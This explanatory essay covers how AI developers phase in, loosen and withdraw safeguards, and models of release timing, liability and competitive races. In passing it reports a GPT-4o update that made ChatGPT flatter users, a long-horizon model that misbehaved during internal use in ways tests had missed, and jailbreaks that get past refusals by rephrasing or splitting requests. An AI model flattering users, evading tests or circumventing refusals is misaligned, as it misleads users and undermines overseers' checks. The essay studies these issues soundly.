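# Why AI developers phase in, expand and withdraw safeguards

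## What are AI safeguards, and how do developers phase them in and out?

An AI safeguard is any measure that limits the harm a model can do once people use it. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as training it to decline certain requests, and others are part of the service around it, such as filters, identity checks and staff who look for abuse. The companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google (maker of Gemini), combine several safeguards and change them often. A company may offer a new model to twenty customers before releasing it to everyone, or block most questions on a subject at launch and allow many of them some weeks later. It may also publish a safety promise and revise it after a year or two.

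### The main kinds of safeguard

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, groups misuse safeguards by purpose in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop people who already have access to a model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards stop dangerous people from getting access at all. Maintenance safeguards keep these protections working as attackers find new methods.

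The most familiar system safeguard is the trained refusal, such as when a chatbot declines a user's request to write threatening messages to a former partner. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this training from methods that remove dangerous knowledge. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves the knowledge in place, so people look for wordings that get around it (jailbreaks). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

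A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the risky ones. Suppose a nursing student asks how a certain toxin stops the heart, and the classifier blocks the answer. With a fallback, the student still gets a reply, but from a less capable model. Anthropic uses this arrangement for biology questions to its model Claude Fable 5 (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report* rates such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks still get past them.

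Access limits govern who may use a model and how much. For example, a free account may stop working after a few dozen messages. Trusted access loosens restrictions for some users, so a biologist who proves their identity and purpose gets looser filters than the public. Age checks are access limits for children. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* set a minimum age of 18, or 13 with a parent's approval. Such a rule protects few children if they can enter a false birth date, so some services ask for an identity document.

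Monitoring detects misuse after it has happened. For example, a developer might notice that an account has produced hundreds of advertisements for a dubious medical product and close the account. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that such enforcement can also hinder useful safety research.

Some safeguards are published promises about how a company will handle its models, rather than controls on individual requests. For instance, a company may announce that it will hold back any model able to help a novice build a biological weapon until stronger protections are ready. Developers collect such promises in safety frameworks. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the framework's "High" capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The word "sufficiently" leaves much to judgement, and OpenAI makes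 that judgement internally. A group of its leaders makes recommendations, top management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

Developers stack these measures so that one can catch what another misses, a practice called defence in depth. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and they fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. Real layers are seldom so independent, since a disguised request may fool both the model and the classifier. So an outsider who learns that a developer has loosened one layer cannot easily tell how much protection users and the public have lost.

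### False positives and misses

A filter can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a miss, or false negative). A typical classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score above which to block. For a given classifier, lowering that threshold reduces misses but increases false positives.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the trade can be. Suppose a service receives a million biology questions, of which 100 are dangerous.

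| Setting | Dangerous requests blocked | Misses | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off | 99 | 1 | about 100,000 |
| Loose cut-off | 90 | 10 | about 10,000 |
| Strict cut-off, better classifier | 99 | 1 | about 10,000 |

Moving from the strict cut-off to the loose one unblocks about 90,000 harmless questions and lets nine more dangerous ones through, or one for every 10,000 harmless questions. Most people would accept that trade-off for spam, but they might well reject it for help with a biological weapon. A developer in that position deliberately blocks a range of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this range a safety margin.

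A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests without letting more dangerous ones through, because it tells the two apart more accurately. Customers see the same result, about 90,000 fewer blocked questions, whether the developer has improved the classifier or accepted more risk. Only someone who can measure how many dangerous requests get through can tell which happened.

### Four changes that people call a rollback

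News stories and company posts use "rollback" for different kinds of events. Loosening a safeguard means it permits more, as when Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August 2026. Tightening means it permits less, as when OpenAI required stricter security in 2026 for work on its most capable models and paused many jobs that did not yet comply.

Reverting means returning to an earlier version of a model after finding an update faulty. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to its GPT-4o model had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode. OpenAI also called this a rollback, though it left users better protected than the update had.

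When a company rewrites a promise, it changes what it has committed to do later, even if nothing in the product changes at the time. For example, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements under stated conditions, one of which is that the adjustment must not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

### Staging a model and staging its safeguards

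One of the two things developers can phase in is the model itself, which goes to a few customers first, then more, then everybody. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way in the summer of 2026. At the US government's request, it began with roughly 20 customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The public launch followed in July, as Nair (2026) reported in *OpenAI to release new frontier AI model*.

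Developers can also vary the safeguards. They can release a model to the public at once under heavy restrictions and adjust them later, or apply different restrictions to different users at the same time. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Anthropic designed Fable 5 for the general public and lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos 5, which it reserves for selected organisations.

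Either kind of phasing depends on the developer being able to reverse a step. A company that runs the model on its own computers can close accounts or change filters overnight. Once the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are public, anyone can copy them, and the developer can't get them back. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

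### The parties and some terms from economics

The developer builds the model. An operator uses it to build a product, such as a tutoring app, and offers that product to users, such as pupils. OpenAI has acknowledged that its word "user" can mean either the business or the person at the keyboard, and the two may want different safeguards. Investors supply money and expect a return. Regulators set and enforce rules. The product can also harm outsiders who never use it, such as a pensioner who receives a fraudulent email that someone wrote with the model's help.

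In economics, a principal is someone who wants something done, and an agent is someone who acts on the principal's behalf but has their own aims and knowledge. An investor is a principal, and the AI developer is its agent. Users who rely on the developer for a safe product are in a similar position to the investor, so one developer may answer to several principals who disagree.

Hidden action is effort by the agent that the principal cannot observe. Customers and investors can see a release date but not how hard the developer looked for flaws beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers, too, have only limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems.

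External harm is the part of a harm that falls on others and the developer does not pay for. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives fully automated copywriting as an example of the general problem. It can suit the people who publish the text but degrade the information everyone else relies on.

### GPT-2 and the idea of iterative deployment

The best-known early case of phased release is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists possible abuses, including misleading news, impersonation and spam. The company released only a much smaller version. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but wanted to limit how many did so at first and to allow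 time for discussion.

In May 2019 OpenAI released a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and gave the larger ones to selected partners. It called this method staged release, in which a family of models comes out gradually so that people can study the effects of each before the next. The full model followed about nine months after the first announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that, by then, partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the generated text out of 10. The largest model scored 6.91 and the next size down 6.72, so releasing the largest seemed to add little danger. Other partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. It had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded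 that it could not be aware of every threat.

From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an online interface (an API) and kept the model on its own machines, so it could now monitor how customers used it. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected or had thought rare. It had prepared for political disinformation but also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI also ran a pilot without one of its early safeguards, a cap on the length of generated text, and learned that the cap had little effect on violations.

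OpenAI came to use the term iterative deployment for the approach of releasing a system, learning from how people use it, and refining the protections. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the fullest argument for it. It argues that if AI improves in a continuous series of steps, each system is practice for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It attributes the caution over GPT-2 to an older belief that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump.

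Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed this history. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of the caution was based on a belief in sudden jumps (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The 2019 documents support his account. The reasons OpenAI gave in May of that year, such as how easily people could use each model size and how soon others would replicate it, make sense whether progress is smooth or sudden. It is harder to tell whether the caution was necessary, because either a harmless model or a careful release could explain the absence of visible misuse.

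Other critics objected to iterative deployment itself. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that it works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the last, and doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit that description. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, said gradual rollouts can expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them. Nolan also pointed out that OpenAI's post omitted staged deployment, in which a small group tries the model and the developer evaluates the results before widening access. The omission matters because a company can deploy iteratively while releasing each version to hundreds of millions of people at once.

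### Practice since then

By 2026, developers were doing more of the staging before public launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with protections at each stage. In September, Google held back its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The European Union's code of practice also includes phased access among the measures developers must consider, according to *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Under this measure, developers first give access to registered API users and widen it only after monitoring has gone well.

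Even a company's own staff may now be the trial group. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring and new tests, and then restored limited use. It deliberately made the first version of the new safeguards conservative, and has since been adjusting them to reduce needless interruptions.

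## When does a developer gain by releasing first and fixing later?

OpenAI defends iterative deployment partly by arguing that developers learn things from people's use of a system that they don't learn from testing, which gives them a reason to release early. But early use can also hurt people, and the developer bears only part of that harm. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes both effects in a small economic model. The paper mainly studies two competing firms, but it begins with a firm that has no rivals, so competition can't be the reason if that firm releases too early.

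### The choice between releasing and testing

The developer has a finished AI product and does not know whether it is safe, but the probability that it is unsafe is λ. A safe product earns the developer 1 in each of two periods if it is on the market, so all other amounts are multiples of one period's profit. An unsafe product causes a harmful event as soon as the developer releases it, and the developer then pays a liability of L. The developer weights second-period amounts by δ, which is 1 if it cares about both periods equally.

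If the developer releases in the first period, it knows by the end of that period whether the product is safe. It keeps a safe product on the market and withdraws an unsafe one. Its expected payoff is:

Release now = (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL

The first part is two periods of profit multiplied by the chance that the product is safe, and the second is a single liability payment multiplied by the chance that it is unsafe.

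The developer can instead spend the first period on private testing. The test detects an unsafe product with probability β, and it never raises an alarm about a safe one. The developer drops a product that fails and releases one that passes in the second period:

Test first = δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

A developer that tests before release gives up the first period's profit, but is liable only for the unsafe products that the test misses. If testing first and releasing immediately both have negative payoffs, the developer never releases.

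### A worked example

For example, suppose L = 4, δ = 1 and β = 0.6, and 100 products each have a 25% risk of being unsafe. On average, 75 are safe and 25 are unsafe, and the test would catch 15 of the unsafe ones.

| Course of action | Profit from safe products | Liability | Total | Per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 75 × 2 = 150 | 25 × 4 = 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Test first | 75 × 1 = 75 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 35 | 0.35 |
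| Release now, withdrawal impossible | 75 × 2 = 150 | 25 × 8 = 200 | −50 | −0.50 |

So at λ = 0.25 the developer releases immediately, although this exposes the public to 25 unsafe products instead of 10. The extra period of profit from the 75 safe products outweighs the extra liability.

For other levels of risk λ, the payoff is 2 − 6λ for releasing now and 1 − 2.6λ for testing first. These are equal at λ = 0.294, and the payoff for testing first falls to zero at λ = 0.385. The developer therefore releases at once if the risk is below 0.294, tests first if it is between 0.294 and 0.385, and never releases if it is higher.

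At a risk of λ = 0.25, the developer expects to lose money in the first period, because its expected profit is 0.75 and its expected liability is 1. If there were only one period, it would stay out of the market at any risk above 0.2. It accepts the first-period loss because it learns which products are worth keeping by releasing them, in effect experimenting on the public.

A developer that cares more about the future may therefore release sooner. If δ were 0.5 instead of 1, releasing now would yield 0.125 and testing first would yield 0.175, so the developer would test first. With a longer future, the developer has more time to profit from what it learns and loses more profit by waiting.

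A better test changes the developer's decision only if it catches enough unsafe products. Choi and colleagues show that testing is never worthwhile unless β, the share of unsafe products the test catches, exceeds δ/(1 + δ), which is 0.5 here. With a test that catches 40%, the developer would release at once any product with a risk up to 0.333 and drop the rest. With a test that catches 90%, it would release at once only below 0.217, test products with risks from there up to 0.714, and release those that passed. Passing this test lowers a 71% risk to 20%, so even some products that are probably unsafe are worth testing.

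### What the option to withdraw is worth

In the third row of the table, the developer cannot withdraw the product. An unsafe product released now therefore causes harm in both periods, and the developer bears the loss twice. Releasing now yields −0.5 instead of 0.5, so the option to withdraw is worth 1, a full period's profit. Testing first still yields 0.35, because a product released in the second period can cause harm only in that period. Without the option to withdraw, a developer would therefore test first at λ = 0.25, and would release at once only if the risk were below 0.135.

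Being able to withdraw a product limits the damage each unsafe product does to the public, but it also makes the developer willing to release riskier products without testing them first.

In this model the developer can withdraw a flawed product but can't fix it, whereas chatbot developers usually try to fix theirs. If the developer could fix any flaw it found in time to earn a normal profit in the second period, then at λ = 0.25 releasing now would yield 0.75 and testing first would yield 0.5. The advantage of early release would grow from 0.15 to 0.25, because release uncovers every flaw and the test uncovers only 60% of them.

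Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, extends this reasoning to a series of updates. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a business step later. In Buhai's model, a firm has the option of a cheap patch, which is easy to reverse, and of a costly pivot, such as moving to a new base model, which is harder to reverse. The firm's best course is to wait, patch, wait again and occasionally pivot. Many safeguard changes resemble patches, since a developer can move a filter's threshold one week and move it back the next. On this account, one would expect a developer to adjust its safeguards often even if its view of the risks had hardly changed. Buhai derives the pattern mathematically and proposes checking it against companies' release notes and safety disclosures.

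### What society would choose

The developer's payoff leaves out two things. Consumers gain C in each period from a safe product, beyond what they pay for it. An unsafe product does total harm of D, of which the developer pays only L. For society as a whole, the two payoffs are:

Release now = (1 − λ)(1 + δ)(1 + C) − λD

Test first = δ[(1 − λ)(1 + C) − λ(1 − β)D]

If C = 1 and D = 20 in the same illustration, immediate release is best for society only when the risk is below 0.143. Testing first is best between 0.143 and 0.2, and not releasing is best above 0.2. At λ = 0.25, society would lose 2 per product from immediate release and 0.5 even with testing. The developer still releases at once, gaining 0.5.

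Higher liability can remove the conflict. Choi and colleagues show that the developer's thresholds match society's if L = D/(1 + C). In the example, this gives L = 10, which moves the developer's thresholds to 0.143 and 0.2. A safe product in the example is worth twice as much to society as to the developer. If an unsafe product also costs society twice what it costs the developer, every payoff to the developer is half of society's, so both rank the choices in the same order.

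In this model, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would be too cautious, because it would receive only half of the benefit. With L = 20, it would abandon any product with a risk above 0.111, although society would want it to test products with risks up to 0.2 and release those that passed.

The formula also relies on testing being free apart from the lost time. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, study a firm that pays for its tests and can keep learning after launch. They find that when liability is set to make the firm withdraw at the right moment, the firm still tests too little and launches too early. In the example above, with L = 10 and λ = 0.15, testing first is worth 0.05 more to the developer than immediate release, and 0.1 more to society. If the test cost 0.07, it would still benefit society overall, but the developer would skip it.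 This happens because a liability that halves all the developer's stakes also halves the value of information to the developer, but not the cost of the test. A court would also have difficulty estimating C and D, and the developer might not have the money to pay.

### Tests that cost money or raise false alarms

Testing uses staff and computing power that an AI company could have put into the product. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) model a firm that divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating its harms, so spending more on investigation lowers the chance that the product succeeds. They cite an OpenAI team that worked on long-term risks. The company promised the team 20% of its computing resources, but the team never received them and was later disbanded.

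False alarms give the developer another reason to release first. If the test in the example wrongly rejected one safe product in ten, testing first at λ = 0.25 would yield 0.275 instead of 0.35. A real evaluation can easily raise a false alarm, for instance when a model gives an alarming answer in an artificial test that no customer would reproduce.

After release, a false alarm may also lead a developer to withdraw a safe product. This can't happen in the model, where the developer learns for certain in the first period whether the product is safe. In practice, newspapers may report a few shocking conversations before anyone knows how common they are.

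### Harms that take time to appear

In the model, an unsafe product does its damage immediately and visibly. This fits a chatbot that starts insulting customers on its first day, but fits poorly if the harm is gradual, such as a decline in what pupils learn or months of growing dependence on a chatbot.

Early release can be less worthwhile for the developer when harm is slow to appear. Suppose that half of the unsafe products in the example seemed fine throughout the first period, and that the developer eventually paid for the harm in both periods. Releasing now at λ = 0.25 would then yield nothing. Even a 15% chance of missing the harm would eliminate the advantage over testing first, provided the test still caught 60% of unsafe products. A short test may also miss slow harms, which weakens the case for relying on it.

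If nobody ever traces the harm to the product, the developer escapes some of the liability, and early release becomes more attractive even though the damage lasts longer. A delay in tracing harm therefore encourages caution only if the developer expects to be held responsible eventually.

### Releases that nobody can undo

Publishing a model's weights almost entirely removes the option to withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases from 2025. OpenAI could revert the flattering GPT-4o update because it ran the model on its own machines. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

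Hosting sites can still delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. But a developer cannot make people who already have copies install a corrected version, and users can switch off any external filter. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release, so the model's safety depends largely on whether that training survives when others train the model further.

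In the worked example, a developer that cannot withdraw its product becomes more cautious because it pays for the harm twice. But a developer that releases open weights may not pay at all. Casper and colleagues point out that different people, sometimes in different countries, often modify these models many times, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable. If the developer expected to pay only 1 per period instead of 4, releasing at once at λ = 0.25 would yield 1, twice the payoff in the original example. Society would lose 7, compared with 2 when withdrawal was possible.

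Choi and colleagues nonetheless recommend public support for open-weight models, because cheap alternatives would weaken the advantage of being first in a market with rivals. They may be right about competition, but their analysis assumes that the developer can withdraw its product, so it gives little guidance on the safety of open-weight models.

A developer can keep some of its ability to fix problems later by delaying the irreversible step. Casper and colleagues suggest deploying a model in stages before publishing its weights. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a related choice, giving defenders a new model before the public, which leaves attackers one generation behind for a while. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the benefit of this head start vanishes as attackers find substitutes more quickly, though delaying an irreversible step may still be worthwhile.

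### Users who do not want the product withdrawn

Even a company that controls its servers may find it hard to remove a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that the backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users. People had come to rely on it for companionship and emotional support. In the posts collected for *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), some users called GPT-4o a friend or described a bond with it, and one compared switching models to meeting a new person.

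The objections were partly about how OpenAI handled the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts the movement's posts by theme and finds complaints about notice periods, the pace of retirement and the readiness of replacements. The largest group of posts (17,335, or about 30% of those it could classify) concerned users' experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in the company. Longer notice might have addressed some of these complaints, but a developer that has found a serious danger may not have time to give it.

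In the model, users' attachment to a product adds to the cost of withdrawing it. If pulling an unsafe product cost the developer 0.6 in lost subscriptions and goodwill, the advantage of releasing first at λ = 0.25 would disappear. A developer that foresaw this cost would therefore test more. If a developer discovered the cost only after release and it was above 4, it would do better to leave the unsafe product on the market and pay the liability again. Attachment also tends to grow with use, so withdrawal can become more expensive during the same months that evidence of slow harm accumulates.

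### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Two other economic analyses examine how quickly a whole society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. Both use a hypothetical planner who weighs everyone's benefits and losses. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the harms.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Their example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after people knew they harmed learning. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely, whether or not anyone is using the technology.

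The planner adopts the technology in a sector once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to be unable to abandon the technology, and how much damage would follow. The planner therefore starts with the least dangerous sectors. Adoption starts slowly and typically accelerates as confidence grows.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that the technology is disastrous and an average wait of 20 years before such a disaster would show itself. Half of the sectors using it would be unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner's estimate of the risk would have fallen from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. The faster-growing technology spreads more slowly because its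 capacity for harm grows along with its usefulness, but faster growth speeds up adoption when the potential damage is small rather than large.

In this model, private firms adopt too quickly because they count only the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, disinformation on social media might be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for the platforms.

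The timescales are only illustrative, and they assume that people can learn about the harms by waiting. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, questions that assumption. If harms come to light only when people use AI, a delay postpones their discovery along with the benefits. A plain-language summary, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without deployment. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a drug damages the liver, but it is much harder to learn there how millions of pupils and teachers will change their habits over several years.

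In a draft of the same paper, Gans (2024) compares a planner who can learn with one who cannot. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even without the chance to learn more, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimist slows down, pessimist may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimist slows down, pessimist does not change |

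The reversible case with learning from use closely resembles the single-firm model. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if harmful, damage of 5, for a net loss of 4. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt it at a probability of harm of up to 0.2, while one who could learn from use and then reverse course would accept up to 0.333. Choi and colleagues' developer has the same limits, 0.2 with one period and 0.333 with two periods but no test.

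When adoption is irreversible, a partial release can be best. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing a harm rises in step with the share of people using the technology. With the same figures, two equally important periods and a risk of 0.15, the planner would begin at about 70% of full use instead of 100%. At a risk of 0.21, a planner who could learn nothing from use would not release the technology, while one who could learn would begin at a little under half of full use. Starting smaller exposes fewer people to an irreversible harm and still gives a fair chance of discovering it.

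The two analyses agree that irreversibility is a reason for an optimist to hold back, but differ on what can be learned from a delay. For a developer's safeguards, the answer probably depends on the harm. Experts can test before release whether a model gives usable instructions for a weapon, and finding out through public use could be catastrophic. Emotional dependence is much harder to reproduce in a short trial, which favours learning from use, but only if the developer can still change or withdraw the model afterwards.

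Gans's argument for speed also concerns a planner who bears all the harm and acts on every warning, whereas a private developer bears only part of the harm and may keep the warnings to itself. Gans does not model firms' behaviour, but cites work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles which finds that private incentives to learn about AI's harms are generally weaker than society's.

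## Does competition make developers loosen safeguards?

Even without rivals, a developer may release a product too early because it bears only part of the harm the product causes. Competition adds pressure because the developer must also consider what it would lose if a rival released first. Economists have mostly studied how this pressure affects when developers release products and how they divide resources between speed and safety, and have seldom studied its effect on filters or other individual safeguards. Their conclusions about competition differ, largely because they make different assumptions about who suffers when a product fails.

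### Two firms choosing when to release

Choi and colleagues extend their single-firm model to two firms with similar products. Each firm can release in the first period, or test privately and decide in the second whether to release. While both are on the market, they split it equally, so each earns half the profit from a safe product or pays half the liability for an unsafe one. But if only one firm releases in the first period and its product proves safe, it keeps a share k, more than half of the market, when the other arrives.

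The firms' risks may also be linked, since developers build their models in similar ways. The correlation ρ is 0 if one product's safety is independent of the other's, and 1 if the products are always either both safe or both unsafe.

Choi and colleagues give several reasons why a first mover might keep a larger share. Its users' conversations supply data for improving the product, its own model can help build the next one, and customers who have arranged their work around one system find it hard to switch. They also cite research suggesting that the data advantage is weaker where extra data soon stops helping. So k probably varies. A company that has built its software on one developer's model is harder to win over than someone who asks a chatbot for recipes.

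For example, suppose the liability equals one period's profit, both periods matter equally, and the two products share a single 55% risk of being unsafe (λ = 0.55, ρ = 1). The private test catches every unsafe product. A firm without a rival would test first, because testing yields 0.45 and immediate release yields 0.35. With two firms, each firm's expected payoff depends on what the other does:

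| Share k kept by the first mover | Both wait | Both release | Releases alone | Waits while the other releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.180 | Both wait |
| 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.215 | 0.135 | Both wait or both release |
| 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.260 | 0.090 | Both release |

If both wait, each has a 45% chance of earning half of one period's profit, for an expected profit of 0.225. If both release, each expects 0.45 in profit over the two periods and 0.275 in liability, which leaves 0.175. So both firms expect to earn more if both wait. The public is safer too, because the test would stop every unsafe product, while immediate release carries a 55% chance of harm.

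With k = 0.8, both firms release anyway. A firm that expects its rival to wait can earn 0.260 by going first, and a firm that expects its rival to release would earn 0.090 by waiting. Each firm does better by releasing, whatever its rival does, and both end up with 0.175. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

Setting liability at the right level does not prevent a race. If consumers gained 1 per period from a safe product and an unsafe one caused total harm of 2, a liability of 1 would make a single firm choose as society would, but two firms with k = 0.8 would still race.

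### Fear of missing out

With k = 0.7, neither firm gains by releasing alone, which yields 0.215, compared with 0.225 if both wait. But if one firm releases, the other gets 0.175 by releasing too and only 0.135 by waiting. Both waiting and both releasing are therefore stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

The rival's release changes the decision because the two firms then share the early losses. A firm that releases alone expects to lose 0.10 in the first period, and the larger market share it gains is worth only 0.09, so it does better to wait. If the rival is releasing too, the firm has only half the market and expects to lose 0.05. Avoiding second place is still worth 0.09, so it does better to release now. In such a market, a rumour that a competitor is about to launch could lead both firms to release early, even if neither wanted to.

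Correlation between the two products' risks makes the race more likely. Being first is valuable only if both products turn out to be safe, because a firm with the only safe product gets the whole market anyway. The chance that both are safe falls from 45% to about 20% if the risks are independent, and at k = 0.7 each firm would then wait whatever its rival did.

In practice, developers' risks are probably partly linked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

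### When each firm waits for the other

Competition can also delay releases. Suppose the shared risk is 59%, the first mover keeps 60% of the market, and the private test catches only 80% of unsafe products. A firm that waits while its rival releases will learn for certain whether the product is safe, and can then enter only if it is, with no risk of liability. Waiting is worth 0.164, compared with only 0.066 for releasing first.

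Each firm therefore prefers to let the other take the risk, and neither releases in the first period. Both rely on their imperfect tests and earn 0.099 each, less than the 0.115 each would have earned if both had released. With a perfect test, neither firm would have anything to learn from its rival, and waiting would be more profitable for both.

Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry because there is less entry than would maximise the two firms' joint profit, but the public may be better off. In this example, if consumers gained 1 per period from a safe product, waiting would be better for society whenever an unsafe product did total harm of more than about 2.2.

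When liability equals one period's profit, competition affects the timing of release only in a middle range of risk. If the risk is below 50%, both firms release immediately, as they would if they coordinated. If it is above about 73%, neither releases in the first period, whether they compete or coordinate. Between these levels, the more likely error is releasing too early when the risk is lower and waiting too long when it is higher.

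The risk at which firms switch from racing to waiting too long depends on the first-mover advantage. It is about 58% if the first mover keeps 70% of the market, and about 64% if it keeps 90%. Above a risk of 67%, a larger advantage makes no difference. Fear of missing out can cause a race even at risks where the firms would otherwise wait too long.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, also concludes that two competing firms release too early, but the derivation is unreliable. It has both firms releasing at the same early moment, although an earlier step in the preprint shows that either could then gain by releasing slightly sooner. The firms in the model also pay nothing for the harm they cause, so they would ignore it even without a rival.

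### A catastrophe that would hit every firm

In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm faces consequences only for its own unsafe product. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models a disaster that would harm all firms, whichever of them caused it. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely.

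If the same total resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

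A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose building AGI first is worth 100 to the winner if no catastrophe follows, but there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 200. The winner's expected payoff is then −20 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200). If a rival will build AGI anyway, a firm expects −80 if it drops out and −50 if it stays in with an even chance of winning. It therefore stays in, although every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI.

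If instead only the firm that built the system bore the loss, staying in would be worth −10 and dropping out 0, so the firm would leave. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, similarly concludes that such a race stops only if firms bear the losses from ruin themselves, and calculates how much private liability this would take. But no company could pay compensation on that scale after a real catastrophe, so the liability would have to take effect earlier, for instance through compulsory insurance.

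The number of firms also determines whether giving them more resources is dangerous. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. But when the number of firms is below the critical number, more resources can still reduce the risk, because firms that expect to benefit from AGI use some of those resources to make it safer.

### Whether one firm can slow the others

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes benefit from promising to go slower and spend more on safety. If rivals believe the promise, they slow down too, and all the firms may end up better off. A competitor clause, which lets a firm's safety requirements depend on what its rivals do, makes the promise less credible.

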